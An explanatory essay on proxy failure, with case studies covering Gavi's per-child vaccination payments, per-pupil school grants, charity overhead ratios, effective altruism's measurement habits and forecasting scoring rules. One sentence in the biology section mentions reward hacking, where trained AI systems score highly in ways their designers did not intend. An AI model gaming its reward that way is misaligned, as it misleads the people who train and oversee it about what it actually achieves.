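Value capture can be difficult to detect by asking people what they value. Nguyen describes an academic who would say throughout his career that he cares about truth and understanding, but who comes to judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal, and then writes more articles like the ones that did well. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the measure changes how the person applies a value but not the value he states. Similarly, an organisation may keep its mission statement, and its staff may sincerely endorse it, while every decision depends on the figures.

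People often consent to this, and Nguyen does not claim that it is always wrong. Many buy a step counter because they hope it will motivate them to walk. But he argues that people do better with values they can adjust as they learn from experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable, then began looking for elegant climbs instead and enjoyed himself. An individual could drop the scale, but a law school cannot change the magazine's formula, and an employee usually cannot change her targets.

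### Selection without intent

A measure can displace a goal even if those being measured don't change what they do, as when a ministry closes its lowest-scoring schools. John and colleagues argue that whatever happens to score well survives and spreads. Suppose a funder supports 100 laboratories. Fifty are careful and run large studies. The other fifty are quick and run small ones, so they publish more papers. Each year the funder closes the ten laboratories with the fewest papers, and ten new ones open, run by scientists who trained in the surviving laboratories and use the same methods. If the new laboratories are careful or quick in the same proportions as the survivors, the number of careful ones falls from 50 to 44 after one year, 31 after three and 15 after five. The last of them close in the seventh year, even though no laboratory has changed its methods and every scientist may want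 to find the truth.

Something similar may have happened in real science. Braganza told the University of Bonn that researchers have known since the 1960s that samples in some disciplines are too small to give accurate results, and that decades of complaints have not solved the problem. He thinks a key reason is that scientists are selected by their publications, and he has built a model that predicts how this should affect published sample sizes. Large samples are also expensive, so some studies would be too small under any system of evaluation.

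In biology, proxies often fail without anyone intending to game them. Many female fish and birds prefer red males, perhaps because the usual red pigments are a sign of good condition. Some male fish have evolved a different pigment that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful with no extra pigment. Training can similarly lead AI systems to earn high scores in ways their designers did not want, which is called reward hacking.

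*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published John and colleagues' paper with 20 commentaries, some of which dispute how widely the idea applies. One rejects two of the biological examples, the runaway growth of ornaments such as the peacock's tail and a race among newborn marsupials. In 1920 an observer saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats, and John and colleagues argue that such races favour infants with strong forearms over healthier ones. Whether this is a failure depends on what the race is supposed to achieve and how well a mother could choose in other ways. This dispute matters less for organisations, where people can usually state their goal.

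Another commentary points out that mental rules of thumb also rely on proxies, but feedback does not make them fail. It suggests that successful rules of thumb work because the regulator's goals agree with those of the regulated, whereas in proxy failure they conflict. The laboratory example is a problem for this view, at least if "goals" means what people consciously want, because the funder and the scientists all want accurate results and the careful laboratories still disappear.

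Competition can also protect the goal. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things makes worse products, loses customers and may go bankrupt, so its managers have good reason to keep checking their measures. John and colleagues contrast this with a story, probably invented, about a Soviet nail factory. When planners counted nails, the factory made millions of flimsy ones, and when they weighed the output, it made a single enormous nail. A builder soon notices bad nails, but a funder who counts papers may never use the findings. However, profit is also a proxy, and a factory can satisfy its customers while polluting a river.

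### What a number leaves behind

An official who has never visited a school can read its average score in a second, but to understand the head teacher's opinion of it, she would need to know the head, the pupils and what counts as a good year there. The historian Theodore Porter explained this difference in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), and Nguyen builds on his account. Descriptions in words can reflect circumstances, but only readers who share the writer's background can fully interpret them. A number leaves out most of the circumstances, so strangers can compare it, add it up and pass it on.

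Porter's history of land measurement illustrates the trade-off. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each of his soldiers one hide would have treated them equally in the way that mattered to them, but only local people could tell him how large a hide was in each place. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a clerk in the capital can keep a register of acres without knowing anything about the soil. But he can't tell from the register which soldiers' ten acres will feed a family.

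Much the same happened to school grades. A teacher who writes comments can advise a future nurse differently from a future lawyer. If she gives grades instead, an admissions officer can average them, sort thousands of applicants in a spreadsheet and discard everyone below a cut-off. Nguyen cites research by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt that found administrators and employers drove the standardisation of American grades because they needed something they could read quickly.

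A warning from the people who made a measure may do little to restrain those who use it. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen reports, the committee behind the index issued the ranking with a long report on the complexity of the subject and called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Prestige may have been reward enough, so this is not a pure case of value capture.

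The same loss occurs between the levels of a single organisation. General managers cannot follow everything a department does, so they give it a target, and its head sets further targets for the teams below. Someone at the bottom may meet every target without knowing what the organisation is trying to achieve. John and colleagues cite a large bank that began to reward branch managers for customer satisfaction and was soon rewarding some of its least profitable branches. One of the commentaries describes a similar drift in drug discovery, where researchers moved from observing a compound's effects on living systems towards optimising its effect on a single molecular target.

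People may also trust numbers more than they should. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a clearer typeface, apparently because they take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Nguyen conjectures that the same habit makes numbers more persuasive, which would help explain why a ranking can outweigh an applicant's sense that a school suits her.

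Distant readers still often have good reason to prefer the number, because they cannot check whether a local opinion is fair. A funder abroad cannot tell much from a glowing description of a clinic. It can more easily pay for something it can count, as the vaccine alliance Gavi did when it paid governments for each additional child they reported as vaccinated.

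## How have philanthropic programmes come to serve their metrics?

Gavi, a partnership of public bodies and private donors, began work in 2000 after vaccination rates in poor countries had stalled during the 1990s. It mainly supplied new vaccines, but its entry rules made it harder for countries with low coverage to benefit. According to *Charting the evolution of approaches employed by the Global Alliance for Vaccines*, it therefore created a separate fund so that eligible countries could apply for cash to improve their routine vaccination services.

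Under the Immunisation Services Support scheme, a government received 20 dollars for each additional child it reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The reported number was a proxy for the goal of healthier children. The government that stood to gain from a higher number also compiled it, by adding up reports from its clinics.

### Twenty dollars a child

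*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) checked these reports against household surveys, in which interviewers ask families which vaccinations their children have had. Most countries do not run such a survey every year, so the researchers filled the gaps statistically to estimate coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They tested whether the difference between official and survey figures was larger when a country was receiving Gavi's payments. Their test allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries at once.

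The payments were associated with a significantly larger gap between government reports and survey estimates. In the 51 countries that received them, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million (uncertainty interval 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out $290 million, but at $20 a child, it should have paid only about $150 million based on the survey estimate. It effectively paid about $39 for each additional child.

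Countries differed widely within these totals. In a press release about the study, the University of Washington said that six countries had overstated their increase fourfold, ten more than twofold and 23 by less, while eight had understated it. In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100 per cent in official figures but closer to 50 per cent in the surveys.

This is proxy failure, because Gavi got fewer children vaccinated than the reports suggested. It's much milder than the rat-tail bounty in Hanoi, since the surveys also show that millions more children were vaccinated. But a health ministry that believes it has reached nearly every child has little reason to look for the half it missed.

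### Could forgetful parents explain the gap?

Gavi welcomed the study but replied that household surveys tend to give lower figures than the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF do, perhaps because mothers have to remember which vaccinations their children had and when. WHO and UNICEF stood by their estimates, which combine government reports, surveys, vaccine supply data and expert opinion.

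Surveys are a noisy standard. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys of Pakistan that put vaccination coverage in 2012 at 65 and 81 per cent. *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, criticises Lim and colleagues for describing an elaborate method without printing a single equation. It also points out that their own check showed mothers to be about 70 per cent consistent from one survey to another, which does not establish that the mothers' answers were correct.

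Parents' forgetting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Worldwide, official coverage had reached 90 per cent by 2006 and survey coverage 74 per cent. If every official figure were correct, the surveys would be missing about 18 per cent of vaccinated children. At that rate, 13.9 million additional children would appear in the surveys as about 11.4 million, well above the top of the uncertainty interval. The calculation is rough, because parents in the 51 countries may forget more than parents elsewhere. But for forgetting to explain the gap, they would also have to have become more forgetful at about the time Gavi started paying.

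More complete reporting could explain part of it. If clinics that used to send in no reports start sending them, the official count rises even if no more children are vaccinated. This explanation fits a country whose official figures used to be too low, but not one whose figures were already above the survey estimates and then moved further above them.

Comparison with the measles vaccine, for which Gavi did not pay per child, isolates the effect of the payments more directly. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2014) compared official statistics with household surveys across African countries. The Center for Global Development's later summary of this work, *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), reports that governments overstated coverage of the three-dose vaccine by more after the payments began, while their overstatement of measles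 coverage stayed constant. Clerical errors and parents' faulty recall should have affected the figures for both vaccines.

The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* reports Sandefur and Glassman's estimate that coverage was overstated by 5 per cent across 41 African countries. Gavi paid for increases in coverage, and a small error in the level can produce a large error in the increase. If coverage rises from 60 to 65 per cent and the government overstates the new figure by 5 per cent, it reports 68.25 per cent. The reported rise is then 8.25 points instead of 5, or 65 per cent too large.

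There is also evidence against a special effect of the payments. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* compared official figures with 71 recent surveys and found that governments overstated coverage of the three-dose vaccine no more than that of four other vaccines, whether or not the country was eligible for Gavi's money. This may be compatible with Sandefur and Glassman's result, because they measured how the overstatement changed when the payments began, while the later paper measured its size. If many of the later paper's surveys took place after the scheme had ended, the change may have faded by then.

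Official figures were also well above survey estimates during the Universal Childhood Immunisation campaign, before Gavi existed. The Center for Global Development accepts that Gavi's incentives may not account for most of the discrepancies. It seems likely that the payments widened an existing gap and that much of the gap has other causes.

### What the figures cannot show about intent

Neither study shows that anyone lied. "We don't know exactly why there is such a striking gap," Stephen Lim said in the University of Washington's release. He suggested poor record-keeping in health centres and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets as possible causes. According to another post from the Center for Global Development, health workers may also find it easier to tick the box than to give the injection, or may vaccinate the same child twice during a mass campaign, and ministry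 officials may inflate the totals.

A national total looks the same whichever of these happened. The eight countries that reported too small an increase gave up money they could have claimed, which is hard to explain by officials' greed. Gavi said it had found no misuse of the funds. To find where the extra children enter the count, someone would have to trace individual children from a clinic's register to their homes, and then trace the clinic's totals up to the ministry.

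The answer would affect what a funder should do. Penalties might deter a minister who inflates the totals, but they would only add to the pressure on a nurse who ticks boxes because her supervisor has set an impossible target.

### What Gavi changed

Gavi suspended the payments while a task team of outside experts reviewed the data. Gavi had chosen government records in 2000 because it needed figures quickly and wanted to strengthen countries' own systems rather than build parallel ones. The team advised Gavi to continue the scheme. Gavi identified 12 countries with discrepancies, then resumed payments to all but seven countries in March 2009.

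The task team also recommended that future rewards depend partly on the share of children vaccinated, not only on the number. In a growing population, the number can rise while the share stays the same. If a country accurately reports vaccinating 70 per cent of a million infants one year and 70 per cent of 1.1 million a few years later, the total rises by 70,000 children. At 20 dollars each, the country would earn 1.4 million dollars without having improved its coverage.

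The scheme may have improved the records as well as distorting them. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* (Trap, Trap and colleagues, 2011) used audits of 421 health units in nine countries, each audited twice between 2002 and 2005. Reporting quality and the immunisation system both improved between the audits, and coverage rose in eight of the nine countries. The countries had received recommendations and support from auditors as well as the money, and the study had no comparison group, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Consistent records can also be wrong if a clinic enters the same false figure everywhere.

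The original scheme had ended by 2014. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) describes the rules for the grants that followed. Countries needed an independent check on their records and two household surveys every five years. They also had to explain any discrepancy of more than 5 per cent and plan how to improve their data. Fan and McQueston doubted that this would be enough, since a survey can reveal over-reporting without improving the clinics' records.

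In the surveys used by Lim and colleagues, global vaccination coverage rose by half a percentage point a year in the 1990s and by two-thirds of a point a year from 2000 to 2006, a difference too small to show much about whether Gavi got more children vaccinated. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compared 51 eligible countries with 37 somewhat richer ones that were never eligible. By its main estimate, eligibility raised coverage of the combined vaccine by 12 percentage points over the period to 2016, or by about 7 with controls for schooling, urbanisation and political rights. These coverage figures come from WHO and UNICEF, whose estimates draw partly on government reports. But the paper also found about 12 fewer deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births, a reduction that clinics could not produce by over-reporting vaccinations.

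Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*, compared countries just above and just below the income limit for Gavi's support and found a less favourable result. Near the limit, the aid displaced other vaccination efforts and did not raise coverage of cheap vaccines that countries already used. Jaupart and colleagues object that too few countries lie near the limit for this method to detect much, and Dykstra and colleagues acknowledge that the poorest countries may have gained more. Both papers evaluate everything Gavi did, and the payments per child were only about 11 per cent of its business. The papers make it plausible that Gavi saved many lives, but they do not show whether paying for each reported child helped.

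### Schools that are paid by the pupil

Governments misreported vaccination figures to foreign donors, but Sandefur and Glassman found that in primary education the governments themselves were misled. Several African countries had abolished school fees and begun to pay schools a grant for each pupil, so the size of a school's grant depended on how many pupils its head teacher reported.

Before the fees ended, official enrolment was on average 2.4 percentage points above the survey figures. Afterwards the gap grew by about 10 points. According to official statistics in Tanzania, nearly every child was in primary school, but in household surveys one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not enrolled.

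Some of this could happen without any false names. Free schooling may lead parents to register children who then rarely attend, or to register a child at two schools. Both would raise the register's count above the number of children that attendance surveys find. But the Center for Global Development regards the desire for larger grants as the main explanation in Tanzania. In Kenya and Rwanda, too, the two sets of figures separated as grants replaced fees.

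The false figures then affect other decisions. A ministry that thinks enrolment is nearly complete may stop building schools in the districts where children are missing. Inflated vaccine coverage figures lead countries to order doses that nobody will use. The unused doses wasted little money when a measles dose cost three cents, but the newer vaccines that Gavi donates cost about $3.50 a dose, and each child needs several.

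### Judging charities by their overheads

Private donors face the same difficulty as Gavi on a smaller scale, since they rarely see what their money achieves. Many look at the overhead ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes on administration and fundraising, partly because it might expose waste or theft. Horvath (2024), in *Philanthropy by the Numbers*, recalls a series of American scandals around the turn of the century, including a United Way president who embezzled $1.2 million and Goodwill managers who stole $15 million.

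A low overhead ratio does not mean that a programme works. Suppose two charities each have a million dollars to spend on distributing bed nets, which cost 5 dollars each. The first spends 5 per cent on overheads and hands out 190,000 nets, but it has no staff to check on them, and families hang only 60 per cent. The second spends 20 per cent on overheads, including staff who visit villages and find out why nets stay in their packaging. It hands out 160,000 nets, and families hang 80 per cent. The first charity therefore protects 114,000 beds and the second 128,000.

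A charity can also lower its overhead ratio without improving its work, by recording part of a manager's salary as programme spending or by leaving some of the work to others. Koch and Klop (2026), in *Effective Altruism's Blind Spot*, say that bed-net campaigns known for low overheads often rely on local health systems for distribution, replacement and waste disposal. Uganda's government contributes about 47,000 dollars' worth of staff time and other resources for every million dollars that donors spend on nets. Including that contribution would add less than 5 per cent to the programme's cost.

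Koch and Klop argue that donors' preference for low administrative costs discourages charities from measuring wider harms, but they do not estimate how much this preference has changed what charities do. The household surveys that exposed the gap in vaccination figures would count as overhead in many charities' accounts, so a donor who insists on low overhead may be cutting the money needed to find out whether the programme worked.

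### Does effective altruism favour what it can measure?

Some donors ask about results instead of overheads. In the late 1990s, the Roberts Enterprise Development Fund, a Californian grant-maker, began calculating a "social return on investment" for each charity it supported. According to Horvath, the return on finding a job for a recovering addict included $12,277 saved in public assistance and $1,880 in extra tax. Under this formula, a charity would earn less credit for helping someone who had never claimed public assistance, however much the job improved that person's life.

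Other foundations adopted similar methods. By 2008 half of all foundations regularly carried out formal evaluations of their grantees, and the Rockefeller Foundation wanted measurable outcomes within three to five years. Horvath says that foundations tended to favour other work over political advocacy and community building, because the results of these were harder to prove with numbers.

Critics now direct this complaint mostly at effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. GiveWell, its best-known charity evaluator, directed about 400 million dollars in 2024. The complaint conflates choosing a measurable cause with letting a measure distort the work. A donor may be right to pay for bed nets because trials have measured their effect, even if a charity is wrong to work along the main roads, where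 it can hand out and count more nets, instead of in the villages with the most malaria.

Choosing measurable causes can be a sensible response to uncertainty, since a donor who discounts noisy estimates will often prefer a well-studied programme. But it is a mistake to treat a cause as worthless because nobody has estimated its value.

Deadlines for measurable results make this mistake more likely. For example, a foundation might have to choose between a clinic that prevents 50 deaths and an equally expensive campaign with a one in ten chance of winning a law that prevents 1,000. The campaign prevents 100 deaths on average, twice as many as the clinic. But even if the foundation backs ten such campaigns, each independent of the others, there is a 35 per cent chance that all of them fail. If it drops any programme that has produced nothing after five years, it would then abandon the better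 option.

Nobody knows that the chance is one in ten. If it were one in fifty, the clinic would be the better choice, and there would be an 82 per cent chance that all ten campaigns failed. Ten failures are only a little more than twice as likely at one in fifty as at one in ten, so they should not settle the argument. People who favour measured causes and people who favour campaigns can disagree about the chance of success for decades.

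Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a share of their income, concedes in *Do effective altruists only value short-term, measurable outcomes?* (2021) that relying on evidence often draws effective altruists towards measurable work. But it denies that they value nothing else, and says that many support efforts at systemic change.

The complaint that effective altruists will fund only what they can measure fits the movement's early years better than its present spending. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, report that many of the movement's organisations have shifted in recent years from global poverty to the risks of artificial intelligence, which are very hard to measure. Critics have attacked that shift as too speculative.

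Taillandier and colleagues also found that members doubt their own figures. One interviewee called large expected values "kind of like magic numbers". Another said that people had widened the margins of error around their estimates over the years. This doubt is some protection against surrogation, although people can doubt a number in an interview and still use it to decide where to give.

### Harms that the estimate leaves out

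Koch and Klop's main objection is that, within a cause, effective altruists have become good at finding benefits that spread beyond the people a programme serves, but have not looked as hard for harms that spread the same way.

The World Bank helped to develop a cash transfer programme in the Philippines. An early evaluation found 40 per cent less stunting (low height for age caused by poor nutrition) among children whose families received cash. Other World Bank researchers later found 34 per cent more stunting among neighbouring children whose families received nothing. The cash had raised food prices, including the price of eggs by 25 per cent, and the effect was worst in remote villages where many families were in the programme.

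Koch and Klop say that the harm almost completely offset the benefit, but whether it did depends on how many children were in each group. In a hypothetical village of 100 children, 60 belong to families that receive cash, and half of each group is stunted. A 40 per cent fall among the recipients' children would mean 12 fewer stunted children, and a 34 per cent rise among the others would mean about seven more. The programme would still help, but less than half as much as the early evaluation would suggest.

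This programme shows that an accurate measure of the effect on recipients can be a poor measure of the effect on their village. A funder who compares programmes by their effect on recipients may therefore choose one that harms the neighbours. The programme does not show anyone distorting their work to raise a score. Effective altruists did not run it, so it provides little evidence about how the charities they fund behave.

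GiveWell tries to deal with such problems by adjusting its estimates. It shrinks the noisy ones and makes separate deductions for particular harms and costs. For example, it takes 2 per cent off the estimated value of cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly, to allow for possible psychological harm to people who see their neighbours receive money.

It also counts the Ugandan government's contribution to bed nets as a cost, but often assumes that the government would have achieved only a quarter as much with the same resources elsewhere. On that assumption, the 47,000 dollars count as about 12,000. Koch and Klop call the assumption contestable and see a neo-colonial bias in the belief that outsiders spend money better than local institutions do. The assumption makes little difference to the result here, because even the full cost is small.

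Their argument is stronger for harms that nobody has put a figure on. They cite evidence that well-funded projects draw doctors and nurses away from public clinics, and a statistical analysis from Nigeria in which each extra dollar of HIV aid per person was associated with an 8 to 31 per cent fall in the probability of routine vaccination. Correcting for noise or running a better trial would not account for such harms. A larger trial of bed nets would give a more precise estimate of their effect on the people who receive them, so GiveWell would have less reason to shrink it, but the trial would provide no new information about the patients of a nurse who left her clinic to work for the project.

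Koch and Klop want evaluators to collect data on people outside the programme, use interviews as well as trials, and deduct something for plausible harms that they cannot yet quantify. But if evaluators deduct more for programmes whose side effects researchers have studied, charities will have a reason to discourage such studies.

### Grants to reduce long-term risks

A funder who wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe cannot find out whether she has succeeded by surveying households. If no catastrophe happens in the next ten years, her grants may have prevented one, or it may have been unlikely anyway. Yet large sums depend on such judgements. According to Taillandier and colleagues, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended more than 170 million dollars in grants in 2018 for a group of causes including risks from advanced AI, pandemics, criminal justice and animal welfare.

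Funders can count how many people attend a course, how many of them later take jobs in the field, and how many papers their grantees publish. These counts are available within a year or two, and a course that nobody attends has failed. But someone who changes careers after a course might have done so anyway.

Two hypothetical courses have 100 students each. In the first, organisers admit people who already plan to work on AI safety. Forty take jobs in the field, but 35 of them would have done so anyway. In the second, organisers look for able people who have never considered the field. Fifteen take jobs in it, including three who would have done so anyway. A funder who counts career changes will prefer the first course, although it added five people to the field and the second added 12. If she renews grants on this basis, organisers will learn to recruit students who already plan to enter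 the field.

She can partly correct for this by comparing the students with applicants whom the course narrowly rejected. That would give her a better estimate of how many people the course brought into the field, but it wouldn't measure how much safer anyone is as a result. A vaccinated child is almost always better off, so even an inflated count of vaccinations is evidence of some benefit. With long-term risks, it can be unclear whether a programme helps or harms. An engineer who takes a course on AI safety may move to a job making dangerous systems safer, or to one helping a company build them sooner, and both would appear in the figures as a career change.

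Paper counts have a similar weakness. A researcher who spends three years finding out that a popular safety method does not work may publish once, while a colleague who tests small variations of that method publishes six times. A funder who renews grants based on paper counts will favour the colleague.

The funder could instead try to judge the risk directly, by asking people how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant would change that. Taillandier and colleagues list forecasts among the tools effective altruists use to decide where money should go. A forecast is closer than a count of students to what the funder cares about, but she still needs some way to tell whether the forecasters are accurate.

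## What is lost when forecasts must be about things that can be scored?

People usually judge forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what later happened. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will North Korea conduct a missile test* (2026), 41 people estimated the chance of a test in February or March 2026. The organisers opened the question on 29 January and settled it on 16 March, so the forecasters soon learned how they had done. A defence minister would probably rather know whether North Korea will ever fire such a missile in a war. A forecaster who puts the chance of that by 2050 at 3 per cent may have to wait decades for a score. Even then, if North Korea had fired no such missile, that single outcome would provide almost no evidence about whether 3 per cent was right.

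Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, she expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero when r equals p. She therefore gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. But the score only works if somebody eventually learns the outcome.

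*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to settle, by which time it may be too late to act, while those that settle quickly are of debatable relevance. Good scores on quick questions are therefore a proxy for the foresight policymakers need.

The Brier score barely penalises forecasters for dismissing the risk of a rare catastrophe. A forecaster who calls a 1 per cent risk impossible worsens her expected score by only 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. They report that some scholars would also penalise underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates, but reject this idea because it would give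 forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They think policymakers should get honest probabilities first and then decide how cautious to be.

### Early signs of distant events

Forecasters can make a distant question scorable by asking about events in the next year or two that would signal the outcome. In 2015, experts nominated three early signs that rapid advances in AI would disrupt white-collar work by about 2040. They looked for signs that were each strongly correlated with that outcome but weakly correlated with one another, since three signs that always appear together give little more information than one. A group of signs is also less noisy than a single sign.

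Nobody will know until around 2040 how well the signs predicted the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit they have no objective way to check whether the experts chose well. Forecasters might predict all three signs accurately and still know little about the labour market of 2040.

As an improvement, they propose a conditional tree, in which forecasters estimate the chance of the final outcome both if an early event happens and if it does not. They rate the early event by its "evidence ratio", the difference between the two average forecasts divided by the typical spread of individual forecasts. For example, a panel might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent if AI passes a hard programming test by 2030 and 4 per cent if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 4 points in each case. The evidence ratio would then be 8/4, or 2. If the early event were instead a particular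 team winning a baseball championship, the ratio would be close to zero.

This ratio measures how much forecasters expect to learn from an event. Forecasters who share a mistaken theory of AI may agree closely on the importance of an event that turns out not to matter. The ratio also doesn't account for how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change most people's estimates of extinction risk, but it is so unlikely that a question about it will almost always resolve "no". A naval skirmish that kills a few sailors is far more likely but would hardly change those estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advise teams to look for questions between these extremes, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, have tried the method with experts on AI risk.

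### Forecasting the other forecasters

Another way to score a forecast without waiting for the outcome is to compare it with other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with good track records into separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They can score a forecast about 2100 within days. If everyone expects the other team to look carefully for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to look carefully too.

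In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. Only the 500 million answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, and expects everyone who does it to reach the same answer.

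Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They offered some participants prizes for accuracy, measured by Brier score, and others prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments (reciprocal scoring). A control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 under Brier scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a secondary measure that used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring.

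People can forecast short-run events about as well by predicting what good forecasters will say as by predicting the events directly. But the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for the best Brier scores on questions that would soon be resolved. When the questions are about the next century, neither team has an outcome to be scored against, and the experiment cannot show whether the method still works.

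The same researchers also ran a test closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies, or bundles of policies, would save from Covid-19. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams were far too optimistic about the pandemic, with a combined median forecast of 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

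The ranking of policies could still be right even though the totals were wrong. Later research supported parts of it, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. However, the forecasters rated a three-week stay-at-home order the best single policy, and several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states imposed. The teams' agreement could not have revealed either problem, because two groups that read the same models and news can make the same mistake.

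Reciprocal scoring can also give people a reason to hide what they know. A forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language can expect a better score if she ignores it when she thinks the other team will miss it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 per cent, though it is higher if they search in the same places. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 tournament, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the difference at 15 per cent on average.

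Good forecasters do not always come to agree. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side changed the other's mind much. With reciprocal scoring, each side might learn to predict the other's forecasts, but that would not show which side is right.

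### A missile launch that did not count

A question can also settle on time without answering what people wanted to know. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. Its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a test missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched a missile, but the department refused to comment on the details because it considered them a matter of intelligence. Tradesports therefore settled the contract as if there had been no launch.

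Gil calls such a question misaligned because its literal terms don't match its purpose. The trouble arose because the rule was so clear. If the contract had said only "launch a missile", traders might have argued about what counted, but a trusted judge could have paid those who had bet on a launch. By naming a single official source, Tradesports removed the judge's discretion to correct a result that everyone knew was wrong.

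Vague questions cause problems too. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. They ended up needing an arbiter to decide what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant. Forecasters who expect this must predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the sales, and some will not bother. Traders may also fear that a corrupt arbiter has placed bets. Tight criteria are therefore best when the question writer can foresee the awkward cases, which is harder for questions about the more distant future. For example, a newspaper named as the source may have closed or changed its standards by the time the question is resolved.

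Who is hurt by misalignment depends on whether forecasters anticipate it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a launch and a 50 per cent chance that the department will confirm one if it happens. A trader who has read the rules should put the chance of a payout at 40 per cent, and an official who takes that price as the chance of a launch will think a launch is half as likely as it is. In the actual case, Gil thinks traders assumed that confirmation would follow, so their price was informative about the missile and they bore the loss themselves. Traders who lost money this way will probably read the rules more carefully next time, which will make their price less useful to the official.

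With enough money at stake, people may also try to change the outcome. On the prediction market Polymarket, traders could bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone went on his livestream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more. Gil does not think such manipulation is common, but expects it to become more likely as the stakes rise.

### Why a good forecaster might lie

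The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest if they want the best average score, but many of them want to win instead. In a contest on ten independent events that each have a 60 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who reports 60 per cent for all of them expects a Brier score of 0.24. If she reports 100 per cent for all of them, she expects 0.40, because the formula above adds 0.4 squared.

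But in some contests the exaggerator comes out ahead. If nine events happen, she scores 0.10 and an honest forecaster 0.18. If eight happen, both score 0.20. She therefore wins outright if nine or ten happen, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ = 4.6 per cent

If she competes against 99 honest forecasters for a single prize, the others will all have the same score. Being honest too would give her a one in a hundred chance of winning a draw. Exaggerating makes her expected score much worse but more than quadruples her chance of the prize. A smaller exaggeration would do even better in this artificial field, because reporting 61 per cent would beat the others whenever seven or more events happened, which is 38 per cent of the time. Real forecasters disagree with one another, so anyone who wants to finish ahead of all of them may have to exaggerate more.

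Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a more realistic contest in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. When she was honest, she finished in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time, not much more than the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. By misstating her uncertainty on two of the questions, she raised this to 17.3 per cent. That figure is probably a little too high because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many simulated distortions, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

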